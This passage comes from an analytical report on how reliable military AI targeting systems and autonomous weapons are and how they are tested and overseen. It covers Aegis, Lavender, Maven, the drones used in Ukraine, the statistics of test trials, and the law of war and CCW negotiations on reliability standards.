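The investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The designers of Aegis never claimed that it could tell one type of aircraft from another, so it could not have labelled the plane an airliner. It did measure the plane's height correctly. The crew overrode that measurement without considering it, apparently more because they believed each other than because they distrusted the machine.

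Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. If Crowe was right, better use of the machine might not have saved the airliner.

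The accident also shows that people checking a machine can add errors of their own. In the drone example, the operator could only refuse the machine's proposals, whether they were right or wrong, but the Vincennes crew introduced a false report that no improvement in the radar would have prevented.

### Lavender

Israel's military has used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to score how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. People approve the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but their approval is the kind of check that is supposed to make an imperfect machine acceptable. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the sister publications +972 and Local Call had revealed the system.

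In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male. They did so even though the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said that officers had at first checked the machine for errors, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system".

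If these accounts are accurate, the check could have caught very few errors. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that a person's score could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for often changing phone numbers. A man whom Lavender flagged for either reason would pass a check of his sex whether or not he was a militant. The Conversation describes +972's claim that another system alerted the military when flagged people returned home, which would have put his family at risk too.

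The Post's investigation, however, reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Reviewing 1,000 names would take less than six hours at 20 seconds each, 50 hours at three minutes each, and 5,000 hours at five hours each. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the first reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute what happened to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

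But the same investigation partly supports the first reports. Two people told the Post that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was a man. Most of the sources were anonymous, and nobody has published records showing how common each kind of review was. Israel's military called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark", and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

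Kahn and colleagues are right that this need not be automation bias. An analyst whose commander tells her to check only a target's sex may know full well that the machine makes mistakes. Training her to be more sceptical would change little unless the commander also gave her the time and authority to act on her doubts. Senior commanders couldn't check the algorithm's findings more closely either, because the reports they received did not show which findings came from an algorithm and which from a person.

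### What training and design can change

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have caught many errors, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission. The rule did no harm in that war because no more missiles came.

The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question a classification. But it did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no counts, so the changes may have reduced the errors without eliminating them.

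After the Vincennes disaster, the Pentagon planned to modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe wanted the Navy to consider displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display would have shown the correct information to the captain, who was relying on what his officers told him.

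Laboratory results on training are mixed. In some experiments, training made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the machine had missed, although student pilots did get better at noticing. Making people accountable for their performance has reduced automation bias, but giving a pilot a second crew member has not. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so it was not necessarily an improvement that the Israeli personnel were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations.

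Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, propose monitoring operators as well as machines, as some carmakers do with cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road. They also want armed forces to introduce AI gradually, because people take more risks with technology they think is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, drove faster and closer to the car in front. Two of the three authors are serving officers, and their proposals draw more on cars and airliners than on trials with weapons.

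Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system, instead of rote drills. An army could also use such cases to test its operators. In an exercise, trainers could mix 20 wrong proposals among the drone's usual ones without telling the operator which were wrong. If she approved 18 of them, the army should require the drone to be almost as reliable as it would need to be with nobody checking it.

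## Whether reliability shown in tests holds in combat

If an operator approves most of her drone's wrong proposals, the army depends mainly on testing done before the drone went to war. Even accurate test results can mislead the army, because they show only how the drone performs in the conditions the testers tried.

### What a run of clean trials proves

The 59-vehicle test for 95 percent accuracy follows from a general rule. If a drone has the same probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, it will complete n trials without a failure no more than one time in 20 when

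(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, so a requirement ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. Testers who are willing to allow one failure have to decide this beforehand and run a longer series.

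Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. It means that a drone that fails more than 5 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. Good drones also fail the test quite often. One with a failure rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A manufacturer who wants a 95 percent chance of passing needs a drone that fails about once in 1,150 trials.

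Manufacturers have a reason to try again after a failed test. A drone that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing one series of 59 trials without a failure, but a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten series. An army should therefore ask to see the results of every series, including the failed ones.

Testers can also overestimate how many independent trials they have run. If they fly the drone past 30 lorries ten times each, they may record 300 correct results. But a drone that recognises a lorry on the first pass will probably recognise it on the second, so the later passes add little information. If the correlation between passes over the same lorry is 0.5, the usual correction divides 300 by 5.5 (1 + 9 × 0.5). That leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent trials, which is too few to rule out even a 5 percent failure rate.

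### How war differs from a test range

More trials don't help much if they leave out some of the conditions of the war. If testers have covered the conditions of 90 percent of combat missions and shown that the drone fails in less than 1 percent of those, it might still fail every time in the other 10 percent. They can then promise only that the overall failure rate is below 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9 percent. Ten times as many trials in the same conditions would lower that limit only to 10.1 percent. Testers would learn far more from a few dozen trials in the missing conditions, which is a practical reason to accept Wood's view that reliability is specific to a use and a user.

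Tests often leave out the conditions that make recognition hard. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition performs well in controlled environments but less well in combat. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken cameras and infrared sensors, and dense towns make targets harder for both the software and its operators to identify. The systems in Ukraine recognise targets from up to two kilometres away in the best conditions, but from about one kilometre on average in combat.

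CSIS describes how Russian jamming in Ukraine cut the communications and shortened the range of the X2, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio. The drone kept to fixed radio frequencies because Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The X2 may have met all of those requirements, but they did not prepare it for the jamming in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while they worked on a successor that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

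A drone may fail more often in combat than in tests because an enemy looks for its weaknesses. A random trial measures how often the drone fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. If it misses one tank in 100 because of an unusual pattern of branches on the roof, and enemy crews discover the pattern, they can copy it on every tank. The miss rate could then rise from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent with no change in the drone's software. In Ukraine, both armies deploy inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS says that AI helps to see through decoys and also that decoys confuse recognition software. Both could be true if each side keeps changing its methods.

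Developers respond by retraining the software. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noted in 2025 that people still had to modify or train the models before drones could work in new or complex environments. Strictly speaking, each retraining resets the count of clean trials to zero. An army that updated its drone every two weeks and wanted 299 clean trials for each version would need 7,774 a year. If it froze the software to keep its test results valid, the enemy would have more time to find the errors.

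Testers can save effort by running each new version on a library of old cases, which will show whether an update has broken something that used to work. But developers who have seen the cases may tune the software to pass them, so the army also needs new cases that it keeps secret from the developers.

### A rescue system that pilots leave switched on

The US Air Force has had good results with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014 and can take control from the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because a hard turn has made the pilot black out, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

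Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that seized the controls during a normal attack run. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Flight tests suggested that pilots would consider an automatic recovery unnecessary if it began more than about a second and a half before the last possible moment, so the engineers delayed the recovery.

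They had chosen a very strict threshold to keep false alarms few, accepting that some recoveries might come too late. This was sensible because a pilot whom the system fails to rescue is usually no worse off than a pilot without it. Designers of weapons can't use the same threshold, because a weapon's false alarm can kill someone, but they could use the same method of measuring what users would tolerate and then building the system to meet that limit.

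In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of Auto-GCAS. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because they knew it had saved lives, though they kept some healthy scepticism. They said its interventions had not damaged its reputation. The researchers also found that a display cue that shows when a recovery is near might change how pilots fly.

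The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of dives that the system failed to stop. But each rescue is easy to confirm, because the flight recording shows how close the aircraft came to the ground. An operator whose drone destroys a vehicle out of her sight rarely gets such clear evidence that the drone was right.

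### Measuring a pilot's trust in the air

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in AI, using dogfights as the test. In a simulated contest in August 2020, an AI program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position at all times, which no real sensor can guarantee. The program won with head-on gun attacks of a kind that safety rules forbid in pilots' training.

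AI programs then flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported 21 test flights over about ten months and more than 100,000 lines of changes to the flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, it did not say which aircraft had won.

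The 21 flights showed that AI could fly a fighter safely near another aircraft under supervision, which had been in doubt, but they can't show that it does so reliably enough for war. Even 21 perfect flights with the same software would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13 percent, and engineers kept rewriting the software.

Researchers at the University of Iowa used L-29 jet trainers to measure pilots' trust in AI. In the early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat followed steering cues from an AI, so that the pilot in the back experienced something like a flight under AI control. The pilot in the back managed a battle on a screen while sensors recorded their physiological responses and gaze. A pilot who trusted the AI would presumably spend less time checking the aircraft and more time on the battle.

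Like the experiments with gauges, this records what pilots do. To find out whether the pilots' trust matched the AI's reliability, the researchers would also have to vary the AI's error rate, and DARPA's announcements don't report results from such a test.

### Drone wingmen on the production line

The Air Force has moved ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. In June 2026 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones (Mehta and Marrow, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, 2026). By the end of July, the first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its FQ-42A (Ryan, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, 2026). General Atomics is now working with Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to meet a surge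 in demand over the next six years (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, 2026).

The software is less settled. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reported that six other companies would compete to develop it. The Air Force can therefore replace a disappointing program without buying a new aircraft, but each additional program requires more testing, because a trial of a Fury with one company's software shows little about how it will behave with another's. If all six programs could run on both aircraft, there would be 12 combinations, and 299 failure-free trials of each would total 3,588 trials.

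Testers would have to run most of those trials in a simulator and show that the simulator resembles real flight closely enough. No one has published how often either aircraft picks the wrong target, or how often a pilot flying with one has to correct it. Production contracts show that the Air Force is confident enough to buy the aircraft, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than an error rate would be.

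### What hit rates in Ukraine measure

The war in Ukraine has produced more figures than any of these programmes, but nearly all of them describe how often a drone hits a target that a person has already chosen. With autonomous terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone until the target is in view on the screen, marks it, and lets the software steer the rest of the way. The drone can then still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. One such drone can lock on from up to a kilometre away, but according to DroneXL (2026), a human still finds the target and commits to the strike.

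The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a practice flight that shows how little information the software may have about its target. A test pilot for the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sat in a van, practising attacks on a car with an unarmed drone. As he turned the drone around, the cursor passed over his own van, and the screen briefly gave him the option of locking on to it. The software could presumably have followed the van as well as it followed the car.

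The published figures come from very different sources. The Christian Science Monitor and Small Wars Journal give estimates for ordinary piloted drones. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers about drones with autonomous navigation. DroneXL (2026) describes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* quotes the president of Shield AI on weapons that use its Hivemind software. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays Le Monde's reporting on the TFL-1 guidance module.

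| Weapon | Reported success | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones, 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | A Ukrainian official |
| Piloted drones, 2026 | Typically 20–50% | Ukrainian sources with fragmentary data |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Interviews |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% direct hits | Sales pamphlet |
| Munitions with Hivemind | 75% or more | The maker's president |
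| TFL-1, first test launches | 10 out of 10 | Test data |
| TFL-1, first combat strikes | About 10 out of 20 | A drone pilot |

Most of the high figures come from people with something to sell, though several agree on roughly 70 to 80 percent. The figures may not measure the same thing. The Bumblebee's pamphlet refers to direct hits, while CSIS says precision with autonomous navigation is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius". The New York Times describes an attack in which jammers stopped two ordinary drones before a Bumblebee struck the outer wall of a building where Russian drone pilots were thought to be hiding. The crew counted the strike as a success, but nobody knew whether it had hurt anyone.

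The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. A rise to 75 percent is fivefold from 15 percent but only about twofold from 35 percent, the middle of the range in Small Wars Journal. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely, which fits its own figures only if the old rate was close to 20 percent. Pilots also decide when to switch to automatic guidance, so the software will look better than it is if they use it mainly for targets in the open, and worse if they save it for heavily jammed targets.

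The TFL-1 module offers a rare comparison between tests and combat. It hit its target in all ten test launches, but that rules out only failure rates above 26 percent. In combat, about half of one brigade's first 20 strikes failed. If tests and combat had been equally hard, and ten of the 30 launches were going to fail, the chance of all ten failures occurring in combat would be about 0.6 percent. So reliability probably did drop in combat, although the figures don't show why. The brigade was still new to the module, its pilots may have flown badly, and the module guides only the last 400 to 500 metres of a flight.

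NORDA's demonstration shows how a test can be easier than war. A driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed. But the reporter noted that the car was slow, the sun was up, no branches or power lines got in the way, and there was no other traffic to hide in. The company has since supplied more than 50,000 of its modules to frontline units, which could provide good combat data if they recorded every launch, including the failures.

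A Ukrainian captain responsible for bringing new technology into his brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This can be consistent with the high hit rates, because whether the pilot or the software is more reliable depends on how much jamming there is. A skilled pilot may outperform the software when the signal is clear, but the software easily outperforms a pilot who has lost the video feed.

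A higher hit rate does not correct a bad choice of target. If pilots choose wrongly in 5 out of 100 attacks, a hit rate of 30 percent leads to 1.5 hits on wrong targets and 28.5 on correct ones. At 75 percent, the numbers are 3.75 and 71.25. In both cases, one hit in 20 is on a wrong target. Better guidance lets an army destroy the same number of correct targets with fewer launches, and fewer stray drones crash near bystanders, but it also makes a mistaken choice more likely to be fatal. None of the figures from Ukraine measures how often pilots choose wrongly.

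### Drones that choose their own targets

A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick its own target there, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

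The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong. The wreckage had no antennas, so nobody could have been steering it by radio. It contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, and the data on it were not encrypted. Investigators found the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and code showing what it was programmed to detect. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

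The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the drone that killed the three people had failed to get round a building. That is a navigation error, and nobody has shown that the software mistook anything for a propane tank, so the deaths should not be counted as a failure of target recognition. The people who launched the drone chose a civilian petrol station as the target. Better reliability would have made the attack more effective but no more lawful, because a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up the tanks there, probably with people nearby.

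One expert told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Investigators haven't established whether the collision happened because the simulator had too few walls. Some of the AI-guided drones that Russia has tried out in the city exploded on impact and others came down intact. The number of launches isn't public, so no one outside Russia can calculate how often they fail.

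Russia has also used a drone called the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and that observers had seen the drones select targets independently. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. It defines this as a machine that can take a goal and work out the route, target and method by itself. A drone that flies to a petrol station and looks for tanks does not meet that definition, but it is still an autonomous weapon.

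Ukraine's own reported test of ten autonomous drones, in mid-2024, is even harder to assess. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats the report as unconfirmed. According to Tom's Hardware, citing an interview in New Scientist, Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Most of the ten drones are therefore unaccounted for. The aerial inspection also can't show how many people or vehicles the drones correctly left alone, so it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate.

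### Maven and the war against Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on one screen and uses AI to pick out possible targets. As with Lavender, people approve the strikes, but the system does the target recognition that an autonomous weapon would have to do. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

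The best-known measurement of Maven's accuracy comes from Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg published in February 2024. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Tests run only in summer would not have revealed that drop.

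If the 60 percent figure is a detection rate, the false-alarm rate is missing. The figure is also nearly three years old, and the software has probably improved a great deal since. The military hasn't published a newer one.

Maven later played a large part in the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what people had programmed them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

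Those numbers measure output, not accuracy. An error rate of 1 percent across the 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken strikes, and 5 percent would mean 650. The actual rate isn't public. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. Analysts can't easily learn this without knowing how often, and in what circumstances, the recommendations are wrong.

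On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and reportedly killed more than 120 children. Many people suspected that AI was involved. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But no published inquiry has established that AI chose the school or misread what it was, so there isn't enough evidence to count the strike as an error by Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, or to rule that out.

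The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility. It also reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. A second program can catch mistakes made by people or another program only if it has different information or makes different mistakes. If both programs use the same out-of-date record, they will probably give the same answer.

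The AI's role is clearer in an earlier case, though there is still no public finding that the AI was to blame. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to a book by Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

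If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven correctly recognised a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. According to the published account, a person made that judgement. A test that scored the software on finding vehicles would have counted this detection as correct.

Shabibi also looked for an effect on civilians in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The article's headline contains a stronger claim, that civilian harm rose. The timing alone isn't enough to establish that AI was the reason, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year. The number of strikes that involved Maven's algorithms remains classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the ones that didn't.

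The military could make that comparison itself. It could also pick 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at random and investigate each one thoroughly, including those nobody had complained about. If the investigators found no wrongful strikes, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. If they found six, they could estimate the rate at about 2 percent, with a range from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. They would need access to the sites and better methods than those used in the civilian casualty reviews that RAND criticised in 2022. The result would apply only to that war and that version of the software, so a commander who planned to use Maven in snow would still have to test it in snow.

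## Whether law should set a reliability standard

A commander who relied on Maven to recognize targets in snow, without testing it in snow, might have to explain that choice to a court. No treaty sets a maximum error rate for judges to apply. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and lawyers have to work out a limit from those duties.

Most of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan haven't joined it, but the duty of distinction still binds them as customary law.

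### Distinction and honest mistakes

The principle of distinction forbids people to direct attacks at civilians. A gunner who reasonably mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not necessarily broken this rule, because lawyers judge the decision on the information available at the time. The rule has therefore never required a false-alarm rate of zero.

An error rate matters more under a related rule against weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket, which could hardly be aimed at anything smaller than a city. The imaginary drone would be hard to condemn under this rule, because on a road where half the vehicles are tanks, 95 percent of its strikes hit tanks. But suppose an officer sent the same drone over the road with one tank in a hundred vehicles, knowing that five strikes in six would hit something harmless. That choice of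 road would very probably make the attack indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, without defining how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, attackers could hardly ever fire. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect one's own troops. A programmer turning "substantial doubt" into a threshold could argue for 80 percent certainty or for 99 percent. Soldiers can apply the rule without a number, but software needs one, so somebody has to choose a figure that the law doesn't supply.

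### Precautions and the available alternatives

People who plan an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Several CCW protocols define feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

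Under this rule a lawyer would compare the drone's error rate with those of the commander's other options. If a second drone in the same depot could do the job with half the false alarms, choosing the first would be hard to defend, however accurate it was. If the only alternative was to shell the road, a drone with a much worse record might be the lawful choice. This is close to the view that a weapon need only do better than a human, but the comparison includes every available weapon and the option of waiting.

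What the commander knew also matters. If test records show that the drone mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks, a commander who launches it in snow has neglected an obvious precaution. If nobody has tested it in snow, she can argue that she had no way of knowing. Accepting that argument would reward armies for not testing, unless lawyers treat testing itself as a feasible precaution.

Some participants in the Geneva talks took roughly this view. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's September 2 session, records a speaker for Utrecht University who conceded that the law of war doesn't separately require predictability. The speaker called it an "implicit operational necessity", because nobody can take precautions or weigh collateral damage unless they can foresee an attack's effects.

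On a flight past 200 harmless vehicles, a drone with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent would make 0.1 wrong strikes on average, while a drone with a rate of 5 percent would make ten. The law prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether strikes on misidentified targets belong in that calculation, but a commander who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't estimate how many such strikes to expect.

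### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would read the drone's test reports and could reject it, ask for more trials, or approve it with conditions, such as use only in daylight and open country. Article 36 sets no minimum reliability, no international body checks the reviews, and states don't have to publish them, so two states could read the same reports on the same drone and reach opposite decisions.

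Membership in the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews weapons properly. Ukraine's delegate observed on September 2 that some non-members have effective review procedures and some members have none.

Software updates make a single legal review less useful. An army that retrains its drone every two weeks will soon be using software that no reviewer has seen. The experts' draft therefore had a separate paragraph on reviewing modifications. Britain wanted it to cover changes with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, so that armies would not need a legal review for every minor fix. According to United Nations transcripts, the United States refused to accept the paragraph on September 3, while Brazil looked for a compromise that would save it. The next day, Turkey said it understood that each state would conduct legal reviews according to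 its own existing obligations.

### American and British policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. American officials have explained that what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon.

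The directive sets stricter requirements for testing. Developers have to show that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for further input. Designers must make it robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, the army has to test it again.

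Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt, so the review wouldn't cover a system used as the Patriot was. The directive doesn't set a maximum false-alarm rate, so two sets of officials could reasonably disagree about whether the same test results were good enough.

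The 2023 version of the directive was still current in the spring of 2026, after Hegseth's January memorandum on AI strategy. Congress has tightened its oversight. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 defence act also requires it to notify Congress of waivers. Legislators can learn from these reports that officials have skipped a review, but not how reliable the weapon was.

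In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It calls on states to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and to reduce automation bias through training. The declaration isn't legally binding. It also contains no figures, so a state that tested the imaginary drone on 59 vehicles before using it in war could claim in good faith to have complied.

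Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform within acceptable limits. The British training card on reliability comes closer to a measurable standard because it advises project teams to set numerical thresholds, but each project chooses its own.

### What states wanted the Geneva text to require

The CCW expert group spent part of its last week in September 2026 arguing about these same words. By September 3 the draft required weapons to be "adequately reliable", predictable and traceable. Traceable means that people can reconstruct afterwards what the software did and why. The two transcripts show what different participants wanted.

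| Wording | Pressed for it | Objected or wanted something weaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" simulations in testing | Mexico, Australia, Ukraine, Russia | Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary" |
| "Adequately" or "sufficiently" before words such as "reliable" and "predictable" | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain, Turkey | A speaker for Nottingham University found "adequately reliable" unclear |
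| "Predictable" and "traceable" | Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, Peru | The United States and Israel preferred to delete the clause, and Britain had doubts about "traceable" |
| Measures against biased data and automation bias | Peru, Mozambique, Ukraine | The United States wanted a closer link to compliance with the law of war |

Israel complained that it was unclear what standards these terms set or how they related to the law of war. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with that law if it couldn't anticipate its weapons' effects. Turkey objected that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for that and would consider a qualifier. With a qualifier, though, each state would decide for itself how much predictability was adequate.

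The Nottingham speaker proposed defining reliability as the "probability of correct function". A legal standard could set a minimum probability, although the speaker didn't suggest one.

States disagreed about how firm the duty to address bias should be. Under the draft, they "should" take measures against biased data and automation bias. Ukraine wanted "must" because it regards such measures as part of the precautions the law already requires. Britain, Switzerland and Belgium worried that the words "as feasible" would weaken the duty further. The United States was willing to drop the phrase, and the Chair removed it for the time being.

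The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), the report contains elements under which states are to limit how they use these weapons, keep the ability to stop or disable them where feasible, and take measures against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models.

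The agreement was weaker on predictability. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's prohibitions, especially the one on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that by November the ICRC was complaining that states had only reaffirmed general principles of the law of war, and that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been left out of the final text despite broad support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

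### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

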